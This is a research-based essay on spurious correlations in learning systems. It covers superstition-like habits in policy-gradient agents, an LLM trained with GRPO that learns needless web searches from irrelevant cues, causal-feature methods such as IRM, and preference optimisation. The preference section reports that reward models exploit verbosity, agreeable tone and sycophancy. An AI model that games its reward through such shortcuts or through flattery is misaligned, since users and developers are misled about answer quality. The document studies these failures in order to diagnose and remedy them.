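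Animals may also find patterns in random rewards that are more elaborate than a link between one act and food. In a 2022 study, Jin, Jensen and colleagues had monkeys choose between pairs of pictures. For one list of pictures, the monkeys earned rewards by choosing whichever came earlier in a hidden order. Another list had no order and the rewards were random, yet the monkeys' choices still followed a consistent order. This doesn't by itself prove that they were reasoning about rank, because a learner that only kept a running score for each picture would also end up ranking them.

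### Accidental rewards in a policy-gradient learner

A trained agent's learning rule is written down, so the effect of an accidental reward can be calculated. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, according to the rewards that follow. Consider an agent that can turn on the radio or leave it off. It has a single preference score θ, and it turns on the radio with probability

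p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

After each choice it receives a reward r and changes its score by

α × r × (a − p),

where a is 1 if it turned on the radio and 0 if it didn't, and α is the step size. Let α be 1, and let the reward always be 1, whatever the agent does. If the agent starts with no preference and happens to turn on the radio every time, its habit grows as follows.

| Times the agent has turned on the radio | Score θ | Probability of doing it again |
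|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

The rule has no built-in tendency to strengthen the habit. The score rises by 1 − p with probability p and falls by p with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

But individual agents can differ from the average. After two rewards, about 62% of such agents will have made the same choice twice, and their probability of turning on the radio will be 0.71 or 0.29. The rest will have a probability close to 0.5. The score keeps changing at random after that, and it changes most slowly when the probability is near 0 or 1, so an agent can keep a pointless habit for a long time.

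The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward, r̄, so that the score changes by α(r − r̄)(a − p). If the reward is always 1, the average is also 1 and the score doesn't change. If the agent has to estimate the average, its score will drift a little until the estimate is right. Subtracting the average leaves the expected change the same, because the subtracted part averages to zero.

Subtracting the average also helps eliminate slightly harmful habits. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 with the radio and 1 without it, and luck has raised p to 0.7. The expected change in the score is then −0.021 per choice. Without the subtraction, a typical random step is about 0.45, more than twenty times as large, so the agent may take a long time to lose the habit. With the subtraction, the average reward of 0.93 is removed first. Turning on the radio then changes the score by −0.009 and leaving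 it off changes it by −0.049, so the habit weakens either way.

If the reward varies for unrelated reasons, though, the drift only shrinks. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the radio. At p = 0.5, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 halves the variance of each step.

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO similarly subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so constant rewards cause no drift. *My FAULT* (2026) explains that every step in an attempt gets the same credit, and that a group in which all the attempts have the same outcome provides no learning signal from that outcome.

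Luck can still affect the credit a step gets when the outcomes differ. Suppose four attempts out of eight succeed, and each step of a success gets a credit of +1 while each step of a failure gets −1. If the model happened to make a pointless web search in three of the successes and one of the failures, searching gets a net credit of +2. In the next group its net credit could be negative, and over many groups it should average out to zero if searching has no connection with success.

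### The agents that waited in a corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, reported behaviour in trained agents that reminded them of Skinner's pigeons. They trained the agents with A2C, a then-common policy-gradient method, on games designed to mislead learners. In one game, Invest, an agent collects a few coins and can hand them to bankers, who leave and later return with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90.

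Early in training the agents moved at random, often bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss of points and gave up the blue banker, then the red, then the green, but later went back to the green. All five trained agents ended up investing with the green banker, running to a corner on the far right and waiting there for the payout. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom. The corner had no effect on the payout, and the trip back delayed the next investment. The agents averaged 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's future, scored 190.1.

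Bontrager and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that an agent was rewarded by accident. It wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payout came, and kept going back. The second is that the walk served as a timer, because it took about as long as the payout. They adapted the standard setup for this kind of agent, which comes from work on Atari games and gives the network only the last few frames. If theirs did too, an agent standing next to the banker's place would have had little information about how much time had passed, while one crossing the board could have used its position to keep track.

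On the second explanation, the agent's position is a proxy for a missing variable, the time since it invested. All five agents went to the far side, which suggests that the distance mattered, but they split between the top and bottom corners, which suggests that the exact spot didn't matter and may have been determined by chance. Retraining an agent with a visible clock would help to separate the explanations, since an agent that used the walk only as a timer would no longer need to walk.

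### Needless searches

Language models that use tools provide a more recent case. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They used 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths questions, for which running code is useful. They trained the model with GRPO and rewarded it for correct final answers.

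In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind. Three cues related to searching: a label imitating an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction about how to mark the final answer. Three others suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook. No cue affected which tool a question needed.

They then ran a counterfactual test, giving the trained agent each maths question with and without the cue. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the cue raised the rate of web searches on DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training.

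| Cue on the factual questions in training | Rise on DeepMath | Rise on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 |

Without a cue, these agents searched on less than 3% of the maths questions. For agents trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by less than two points. In the most extreme case, the web-index label raised searches on GSM8K from 0.9% to 40.1% but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. A developer who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the problem. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K more, by 11.8 points, while raising searches by 9.5 points, so needless searches can't explain the whole drop even if every one of them turned a right answer into a wrong one.

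The reverse arrangement produced no comparable effect. When agents were trained with code-like cues on the maths questions, those cues raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the cue with the largest effect had already raised them by 3.4 points before training. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents had learned the factual task but not the maths task. Over training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths questions stayed between 45% and 50%.

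But the code-like cues might simply have been weaker. To check, the researchers swapped them.

| | Cue on factual questions in training | Cue on maths questions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like cue | Up to 39.2 points more searches | At most 2.2 points more Python calls |
| Code-like cue | At most 3.5 points more searches | At most 5.2 points more Python calls |

A large effect appeared only when the agent had improved at the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool. The evidence that meaning matters is fairly direct, since the same factual questions produced a strong effect with one kind of cue and almost none with the other. The evidence that improvement matters is weaker because it comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many ways. The policy-gradient rule suggests a slightly different explanation, that a cue gains influence when training strengthens the tool use that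 accompanies it. If calling Python didn't increase the agents' reward on the maths questions, training would have given a cue little influence.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the answer-format cue that were factual. When all of them were factual, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points. The rise was 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 at 80%. The effect disappeared at 70%, and it was at most 2.1 points at 60% and 50%. That looks like a threshold between 70% and 80%, but the researchers trained only one agent at each level and don't claim that the threshold would be the same for other cues or longer training.

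Finally, they changed the reward. A second language model classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. A correct answer earned 1, so two unnecessary calls cancelled it out. With this penalty, none of the three search-like cues raised searches by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths questions was about the same as without cues or better. The penalty applies to the decision to call a tool, whereas the original reward was the same for a correct answer with or without a useless search. The reported tests of the penalty used maths questions, so they don't show whether the agents still searched whenever a factual question required it.

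### Finding the step that earned the reward

The judge's task was easy because a maths problem almost never requires a web search. In a longer task, it may be much harder to tell which step led to success. *AdaStep* (2026) describes credit for a whole attempt as accurate but coarse, and credit for individual steps as finer but noisy, since what happens after a step also depends on luck. If step-level signals could reliably identify the steps that matter, they would keep agents from crediting useless ones.

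Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested several of these signals on a model doing household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld. The test compared them with the results of replaying the model's decisions. A replay restores a run to the moment before an action, makes the model take either that action or one of four alternatives, and lets it continue from there. The contribution of an action is then

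P(success | original action) − average of P(success | alternative).

This is an intervention, like flipping switch A and watching the lamp. By this measure, about 30% of the decisions had a detectable effect on the outcome.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, tested a judge model's scores, a measure of how likely an action seems once the outcome is known, and the agent's own confidence, and concluded that none of them identified the important steps better than chance. The revised version makes weaker claims. The judge's ranking of the steps in a run agreed slightly with the replays, with a median correlation of 0.11, which was unlikely to be luck. The hindsight measure had a median correlation of 0.02, which could easily have been luck. But Zhang could not establish that the judge's scores did better than a shuffled copy of them.

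Even replay estimates a decision's contribution imprecisely. Zhang ran 27,520 continuations from 172 decisions and split them into two independent sets. The estimated contributions had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 between the sets, but their rank correlation was only 0.33. Each option had 16 continuations per set. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.25/16), or 12.5 percentage points, so small contributions are hard to detect. Only 3 of the 172 contributions were clearly different from zero.

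Zhang also tested whether the signals could help rescue 30 failed runs. Returning to a step where the agent had low confidence and taking the most promising alternative action raised the success rate by 8.5 points compared with repeating the original action. This was only 3.3 points better than returning to a randomly chosen step, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Trying a different action therefore helped, but it is unclear whether using low confidence to choose the step added to the benefit.

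These experiments cover one main model in one simulator, and they don't show that step-level credit is useless. As Zhang points out, adding a suitable baseline to the credit can change how the steps rank without changing the expected update, so a signal can rank steps poorly and still train a model well. But a high score from one of these signals doesn't mean that the step caused the success.

### How far the comparison holds

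Skinner's pigeons most closely resemble the policy-gradient agent with a constant reward. The bird gets food and the agent gets a reward of 1 whatever they do, so chance can strengthen a useless act in both. After the food stopped, Skinner's bird eventually stopped hopping, but the agent would keep its habit indefinitely, because a reward of zero changes nothing under the simplest version of the policy-gradient rule.

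The needless searches fit the comparison with superstition less well. In the runs with the strongest effects, every factual question had the cue and no maths question did, so the cue did predict that a search would help. The agents learned a shortcut from a real correlation rather than a coincidence, and it failed when the researchers put the cue on a maths question. The nearest animal case is Herrnstein and Morse's pigeon, which had earned its food by pecking before the rule changed. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Subtracting the average reward stops the drift caused by a constant reward, but GRPO already does a similar subtraction, and the agents in *Spurious Tool Use* learned the cue anyway.

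The word "superstition" also suggests a false belief, but none of these experiments demonstrates one. Bontrager and colleagues describe Skinner as proposing that pigeons assumed their movements influenced the food, but he wrote only that a bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation". The policy-gradient agent forms its habit without a belief, because its only memory is the score θ, which determines how often it turns on the radio. It stores nothing about what the radio does, so it can't be wrong about that. A language model stores far more and might represent a search as useful for a maths problem, but we can't infer this from the rise in searches, because a cue could trigger the search without any such representation.

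## Whether a model should rely only on causes

A tenant who uses the strip of light under the door to predict whether the lamp is on will be right every ordinary evening, although the strip has no effect on the lamp. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts this way has made a mistake. Some want models to rely only on causes, because predictions from causes stay accurate through changes that make other predictions fail. Others would let a model use any variable that continues to predict the outcome.

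### Why causes are stable

The argument for relying only on causes is that the probability of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, provided the mechanism that produces the outcome does not. The positions of the two switches determine whether the lamp is on, and they still do if the neighbours start using switch B more often, someone lays a towel along the door or the landlord removes the pilot light. This holds only for the full set of causes, since the probability that the lamp is on given switch A alone depends on how the neighbours use B.

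Most datasets don't label which features are causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed identifying them by comparing environments, batches of data collected under different conditions. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% of those in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, but the look of a cow should stay the same. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together hides this difference.

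Their worked example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

In the corridor, X₁ could be the setting of a dimmer, Y the lamp's brightness and X₂ the reading of a light meter under the door. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear rule in each and its mean squared error.

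| Features used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone has the same weight in both environments. But its error is 11 times that of the best rule in one environment and 21 times in the other. Its advantage is that tampering with X₂ doesn't affect it. If someone sets X₂ to a million, a rule that uses both features will be wrong by more than 900,000.

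### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A model has two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that predicts from them. IRM minimises the total error over the training environments, on the condition that the same w is the best classifier for Φ in each environment. A representation that includes X₂ fails this condition because the best weight for X₂ differs between environments.

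The condition is hard to enforce directly, so in practice the method minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

- Φ is now the whole predictor, and e runs over the training environments.
- R_e(Φ) is the average error in environment e. Minimising this term alone is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM).
- w is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1. The derivative measures how the error in environment e would change if every prediction became slightly larger, and at the best scale it is zero.
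- λ sets the weight of this penalty against ordinary accuracy.

When the two environments are pooled, the best rule that uses only X₂ multiplies it by about 0.97. This multiplier is slightly too large for the first environment and too small for the second, so the rule is penalized in both. In this example, the only linear rules with no penalty in either environment are "predict X₁" and "always predict zero". Predicting X₁ has the smaller error, so the method finds the causal rule when λ is large enough.

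IRM needed only two environments because there was only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, called environmental features, varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

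Suppose, for example, that the label is +1 or −1 and every feature has noise of variance 1. An invariant feature averages 1 times the label in every environment. Two environmental features, u and v, average 1 and 2 times the label in the first training environment, and 2 and 1 times the label in the second. Each is unstable, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both environments, so it appears invariant. If the labels are equally common, the sign of u + v is wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 16% for the sign of the invariant feature, so the objective favours the sum. In a new environment where both features' relations to the label reverse, the sum will be wrong 98% of the time. A third training environment, where u and v each averaged 1 times the label, would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 2 times the label there instead of 3.

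A photograph can have thousands of environmental features, far more than the number of environments anyone has data from. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear models, some predictors almost satisfy the IRM objective and look nearly identical to the invariant predictor on the training data. On sufficiently different data, these predictors behave like a model trained the ordinary way, and if the correlations reverse, their accuracy is close to zero. Kamath et al. (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training and is extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample.

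These results weaken the practical case for relying on causes, because a model can't rely on causes that its training method fails to find. They don't refute the claim that causes are stable.

### What an agent must know in order to adapt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data.

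Suppose an agent scores a point for saying correctly whether the lamp is on. It can't see the corridor, but someone tells it that B is down and that A is up with probability q. The lamp has a bad contact, so it lights on only 90% of the evenings when the switches differ. The probability of light is therefore 0.9q, and the best answer changes from "off" to "on" when q passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An observer who sees the value of q at which the agent changes its answer can calculate the 90% from it. Repeating this for other settings reveals how the switches control the lamp. The proof applies the same method to a general network of causes.

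The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on the variables in its environment, and under random mixtures of these. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the values of the others.
- "Doing well" means having a small regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. With zero regret, the agent's choices determine the causal model exactly. With a small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be lost.
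- The agent's decision must not affect the environment, as when a classifier labels an image. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. If a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and leaves its average alone, for example, it may never affect the best decision.

Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To judge their risk without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease affects its symptoms.

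This is a demanding standard, and an agent that handles only a few kinds of shift may need much less. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model, because the training data may not determine one.

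The theorem also doesn't imply that a model should ignore everything except causes. An agent that understands the corridor knows that the lamp causes the strip and that a towel can hide the strip. When it knows there is no towel, its best policy is to look at the strip.

### The case for symptoms

Doctors routinely diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. Suppose half of all patients were exposed to an infection, and 15% of the exposed patients have it, compared with 5% of the unexposed. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients.

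A model that uses only the cause, exposure, should always answer "not infected", since even an exposed patient is probably not infected. It is right 90% of the time but finds no infections. A model that also uses fever should answer "infected" for exposed patients with a fever. It is right 92.5% of the time and finds about two-thirds of the infections.

If patients start taking a drug that lowers the fever rate among the infected to 10%, the model that uses fever is right only 86.5% of the time, which is worse than the model without it. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) objects that models using symptoms assume nobody will ever intervene on the symptoms. But the drug has to be fairly effective to reverse the ranking, because the model that uses fever remains more accurate until the fever rate among the infected falls below 57%.

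Even features that mean nothing to people can carry real information. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that this is true of the tiny changes to an image that can fool a classifier but that people can't see. They altered photographs so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, labelled the altered picture "cat", and trained a new network only on such pictures. Almost every label looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so it must have learned patterns that people don't notice but that are associated with cats in real photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks rely on "statistically informative but non-causal features".

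### Four meanings of "spurious"

Whether a network that uses such patterns has gone wrong depends on what we wanted from it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers and analysed 65 of them closely. They found that researchers seldom apply the statistical definition, on which a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. In practice, researchers call a correlation spurious for one of four reasons:

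- it is irrelevant to the task
- it fails to generalise to new data
- a person doing the task would not use it
- using it causes harm.

The metal marker in the chest X-rays is spurious in all four senses, but other features are spurious in only some of them. For example, the brightness of the night sky correlates with the range of the tides because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that it could be useful for predicting tides.

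Comments that mention certain minority groups, by contrast, are more often abusive, because these groups attract a lot of abuse. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable. A filter that relies on it will generalise, but it will also flag harmless comments by or about members of those groups, so the feature is spurious in the sense of being harmful.

Ilyas and colleagues found patterns that predict well on ordinary test data but that people do not use. Relying on such patterns is a defect if the aim is to imitate human vision, but it may be the purpose of a medical system meant to detect what doctors miss.

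Whether a correlation generalises depends on which changes in distribution someone decides matter. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to hold under every conceivable distribution, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers now use "spurious" for features that the label causes. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because they don't consider a correlation between a cause and its effect spurious.

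### Sixteen tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared how well models generalise when they use only causal features and when they use all available ones. They used 16 tabular prediction tasks, including income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset had several domains, so they could train a model on some groups of people and test it on others.

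The researchers used published research to decide which features were causes. For example, they classed four of the 25 features in the diabetes data as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included these four and others such as obesity, which may contribute to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. They classed six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as effects.

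Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in new domains than models limited to the causal features. The causal features led to a smaller loss only for death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome, like the model given only exposure.

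Adding effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them, even though effects alone predicted no better than always giving the same answer. In two of those tasks, effects alone did extremely badly in new domains.

Causal algorithms didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough domains to test them, IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms meant to discover causes usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

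Nastl and Hardt admit that some of the classifications are probably wrong. They checked whether misclassifying a single feature could explain the results and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, produced exceptions. In that task, accuracy in new domains improved without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, and that feature is clearly a cause.

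They suggest a simple explanation. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best rule in one is also the best in the other, whether or not it uses causes. If a table has enough information to get close to that rule, leaving features out can only make predictions worse.

### A reply from the causal side

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. This relation changed most for many of the features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income data, and hardly at all for many non-causal features. They argue that if a complete set of causes should be stable, then either some of these features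 were not causes or other causes were missing from the data.

They also ran a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the cause, r is a set of non-causal features and s sets the strength and direction of their association with y. They trained linear models with s = 1. When they tested with s = 1 again, the model with all the features won. When they reversed the association, with s = −1, the causal model won.

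If x and r are independent, the features in r have unit variance and there is plenty of training data, then by the formula the causal model's squared error exceeds the noise by s²|b|², and the full model's by (s − 1)²|b|². These are equal at s = 1/2, so the non-causal association is worth ignoring only if it loses more than half its strength, however strong it was to begin with.

The simulation shows that such a reversal would favour causes, but it gives no reason to expect one in census data. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues find signs that those assumptions did not hold. For someone building a model from such a table, it makes little difference whether the causal features failed because the theory was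 wrong or because the table left out some causes.

### Whether the tests penalise spurious features

The comparison also depends on the size of the shift in the test. Machlanski and colleagues point out that if a model with spurious features starts ahead, a small shift may not be enough to cancel its lead. A benchmark with only small shifts will then favor models that use the spurious features it was meant to detect.

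Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the data used to choose and test a model often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. They compared methods for correcting this reliance when few examples in the data broke the correlation. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than the others, but the data for choosing between models had too few examples that broke the correlation to make the choice reliable.

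Researchers can also build a test on which a model that relies on a spurious feature does very badly. In coloured versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, colour agrees with the label most of the time during training, and this relation changes in the test. In the version used by *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training set and 80% in another. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simplified simulation in which colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 14% on the test, while a predictor that used only shape scored about 85%.

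*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that differences between benchmarks explain much of the disagreement. Images of coloured digits, or of birds against land and water, have a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly, which suits methods designed to remove it. In DomainBed, a widely used collection of image tests, and others like it, the shifts are subtler and involve many features at once. Even on coloured digits, IRM's advantage could be small. With 2,000 training images, it scored 91.0% under the changed colours, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training and 93.0% for a network given the digits in grey. IRM's lead over ordinary training is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

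Training against spurious cues can also make a model worse at ordinary questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, varying the proportion of examples with a misleading cue. As the proportion rose, both models got better at resisting kinds of cue they had not seen in training, but worse at ordinary questions.

### Which changes favour which side

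In the corridor example, whether a model should rely only on causes depends heavily on the kind of change. The table compares a tenant who uses both switches with one who looks only at the strip of light. Each switch is up half the time except in the first row.

| Change in the corridor | Right using the switches | Right using the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours use the switches differently | 100% | 100% |
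| A towel covers the strip on half the evenings, at random | 100% | 75% |
| The bulb burns out | 50% | 100% |
| An electrician rewires the lamp to light when the switches match | 0% | 100% |

Causes are more reliable than other features when something interferes with those features, as the towel does with the strip and the drug does with fever. This is most likely when someone has a reason to interfere, or when a feature depends on local practice, as the markers in the X-rays do.

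Effects are more reliable predictors than causes when the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes seem to have improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California, and that social scientists regard such variation as normal. A model that learned to predict results from class size in Tennessee would overestimate the benefit of smaller classes in California, whereas last month's test scores might predict results well in both states.

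A tenant who relied only on causes would be right in every row if they included the state of the bulb and the wiring, which are causes too. But both were constant on every evening in the notebook, so the tenant could not have learned from it to include them.

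## Whether more data from the same source removes the error

More data from the same source removes the errors that come from coincidence. If a radio has matched the lamp only by luck, a learner that observes more evenings will soon see them differ, because the chance of a perfect match halves every evening.

Other errors come from the source, so collecting more data from it doesn't shrink them. A longer notebook doesn't correct a bias in which visits the tenant records, and it doesn't stop the radio from standing in for a missing switch. If the radio and the lamp never differ on any evening in the corridor, a longer notebook won't contain an evening when they do.

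### Learning from preferences

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on preferences. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

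Preferred answers often share features that have little to do with quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argued that even unlimited preferences would not cure this. In their simplest model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features are causal, meaning here that they determine how good the answer is, and the rest are spurious. Let Δ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. DPO then minimises the average of

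log(1 + e^(−βθ·Δ)),

where θ is the change in the weights since preference training began, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences.

As long as the scores βθ·Δ stay small, the solution is approximately

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

Here μ is the average of Δ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. Suppose there is one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, in units that make each squared difference average 1. The weight on length is then

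θ_length = (2/β) × (μ_length − ρ × μ_accuracy) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the average product of the two differences. It is positive if the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be the longer one.

A model can learn a weight on length in two ways. One, which Moya and colleagues call "mean spurious bias", occurs when winners are longer on average, so that μ_length is above zero. With ρ = 0, β = 1 and μ_length = 0.05, the weight on length is 0.1.

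The other route, which they call "correlation leakage", works even if winners and losers are equally long on average. With μ_length = 0, μ_accuracy = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the weight on length is −0.13. Accuracy helps an answer win, and longer answers tend to be more accurate, so winners should be longer on average. Since they aren't, the shorter of two equally accurate answers must win more often, and the model learns to prefer it, which makes the weight negative.

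This is a problem for the obvious remedy of balancing the data until winners and losers have the same average length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses a similar remedy for writing style, acknowledges that cancelling the average difference doesn't remove the leakage.

### What the infinite-data theorem assumes

By the main theorem, the weight on spurious features is "generically" not zero if either route is open. Since μ and Σ are averages over the whole population of pairs, collecting more pairs gives better estimates of them but doesn't change them. Another theorem splits the model's shortfall after deployment into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part due to the change in conditions, which does not. The spurious weight on length does harm only if the relation between length and quality changes from what it was in training.

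The theorem seems to conflict with a standard result in statistics. A logistic regression of the correct form, fitted to unlimited data, gives zero weight to any feature that adds nothing once the others are known. Suppose people judge by accuracy alone, and the first answer in a pair wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2d)),

where d is its lead in accuracy. (This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options.) Keep β = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Then μ_accuracy is about 0.1. Winners are also longer, by about 0.05 on average, but only because they are more accurate. The weight on length is

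2 × (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 0.

Both routes are open, and they cancel exactly. The weight on accuracy comes out at 0.2, which is correct.

The word "generically" excludes this case. It means that the theorem may fail for some combinations of μ and Σ, but a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing one. In real data, though, μ and Σ are not independent draws. If people judge by accuracy alone and the model can measure accuracy, the cancellation follows from how they choose. Moya and colleagues also assume that preferences stay the same when spurious features change and causal ones don't, which makes the excluded case more likely.

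A correlation between length and accuracy is therefore not enough to make the error survive unlimited data. Something must also break the cancellation, and there are several candidates:

- People may reward length itself, choosing the longer of two equally accurate answers. A model that predicts their choices well must then use length. Moya and colleagues give raters like this as an example, although such raters violate the assumption that preferences ignore spurious features.
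- The model may lack some of the features that people judge by, or measure them badly. Length then serves as a proxy for the missing information, just as the variable w earned a weight of 1.5 by standing in for z.
- The weighted sum may be the wrong formula. If accuracy matters only above some threshold, for example, length may pick up part of the pattern that the sum cannot express.
- Training may stop early, or a penalty may keep the weights small. At the first step of training, the weight on length moves in proportion to μ_length, whatever its final value would be. Later steps have to bring it back.

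The first two are common in practice, so the theorem's conclusion is probably right for much real preference data. But the reason is that the labels contain something the model's causal features cannot explain. This is either omitted-variable bias again or bias in the people who supplied the labels.

The linear simulations give mixed support to the theorem. In one, labels depended only on causal features, and the spurious features were correlated with the causal ones. The spurious weights rose, overshot the formula's prediction and then drifted down. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to scores that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. One would also expect a rise and then a fall if early steps had added weight that later steps were removing.

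Another simulation reversed the spurious features at test time, and accuracy levelled off just below 50% as the number of pairs grew to 50,000. In the paper's list of settings, labels depend only on the causal features. If so, a logistic model with enough data should learn the right weights, and the reversal should not affect it. But in the paper's general description of its linear data, labels depend on all the features, including the spurious ones, which could explain the plateau.

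### From 2,000 pairs to 128,000

Moya and colleagues also trained a neural network on artificial pairs of answers. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to win. Ten causal features were noisy measures of this quality, and the spurious features included one strong shortcut. A fixed random network scrambled all the features together, so the trained network had to learn which signals to use.

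When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations in the test, accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% that guessing would achieve. It stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

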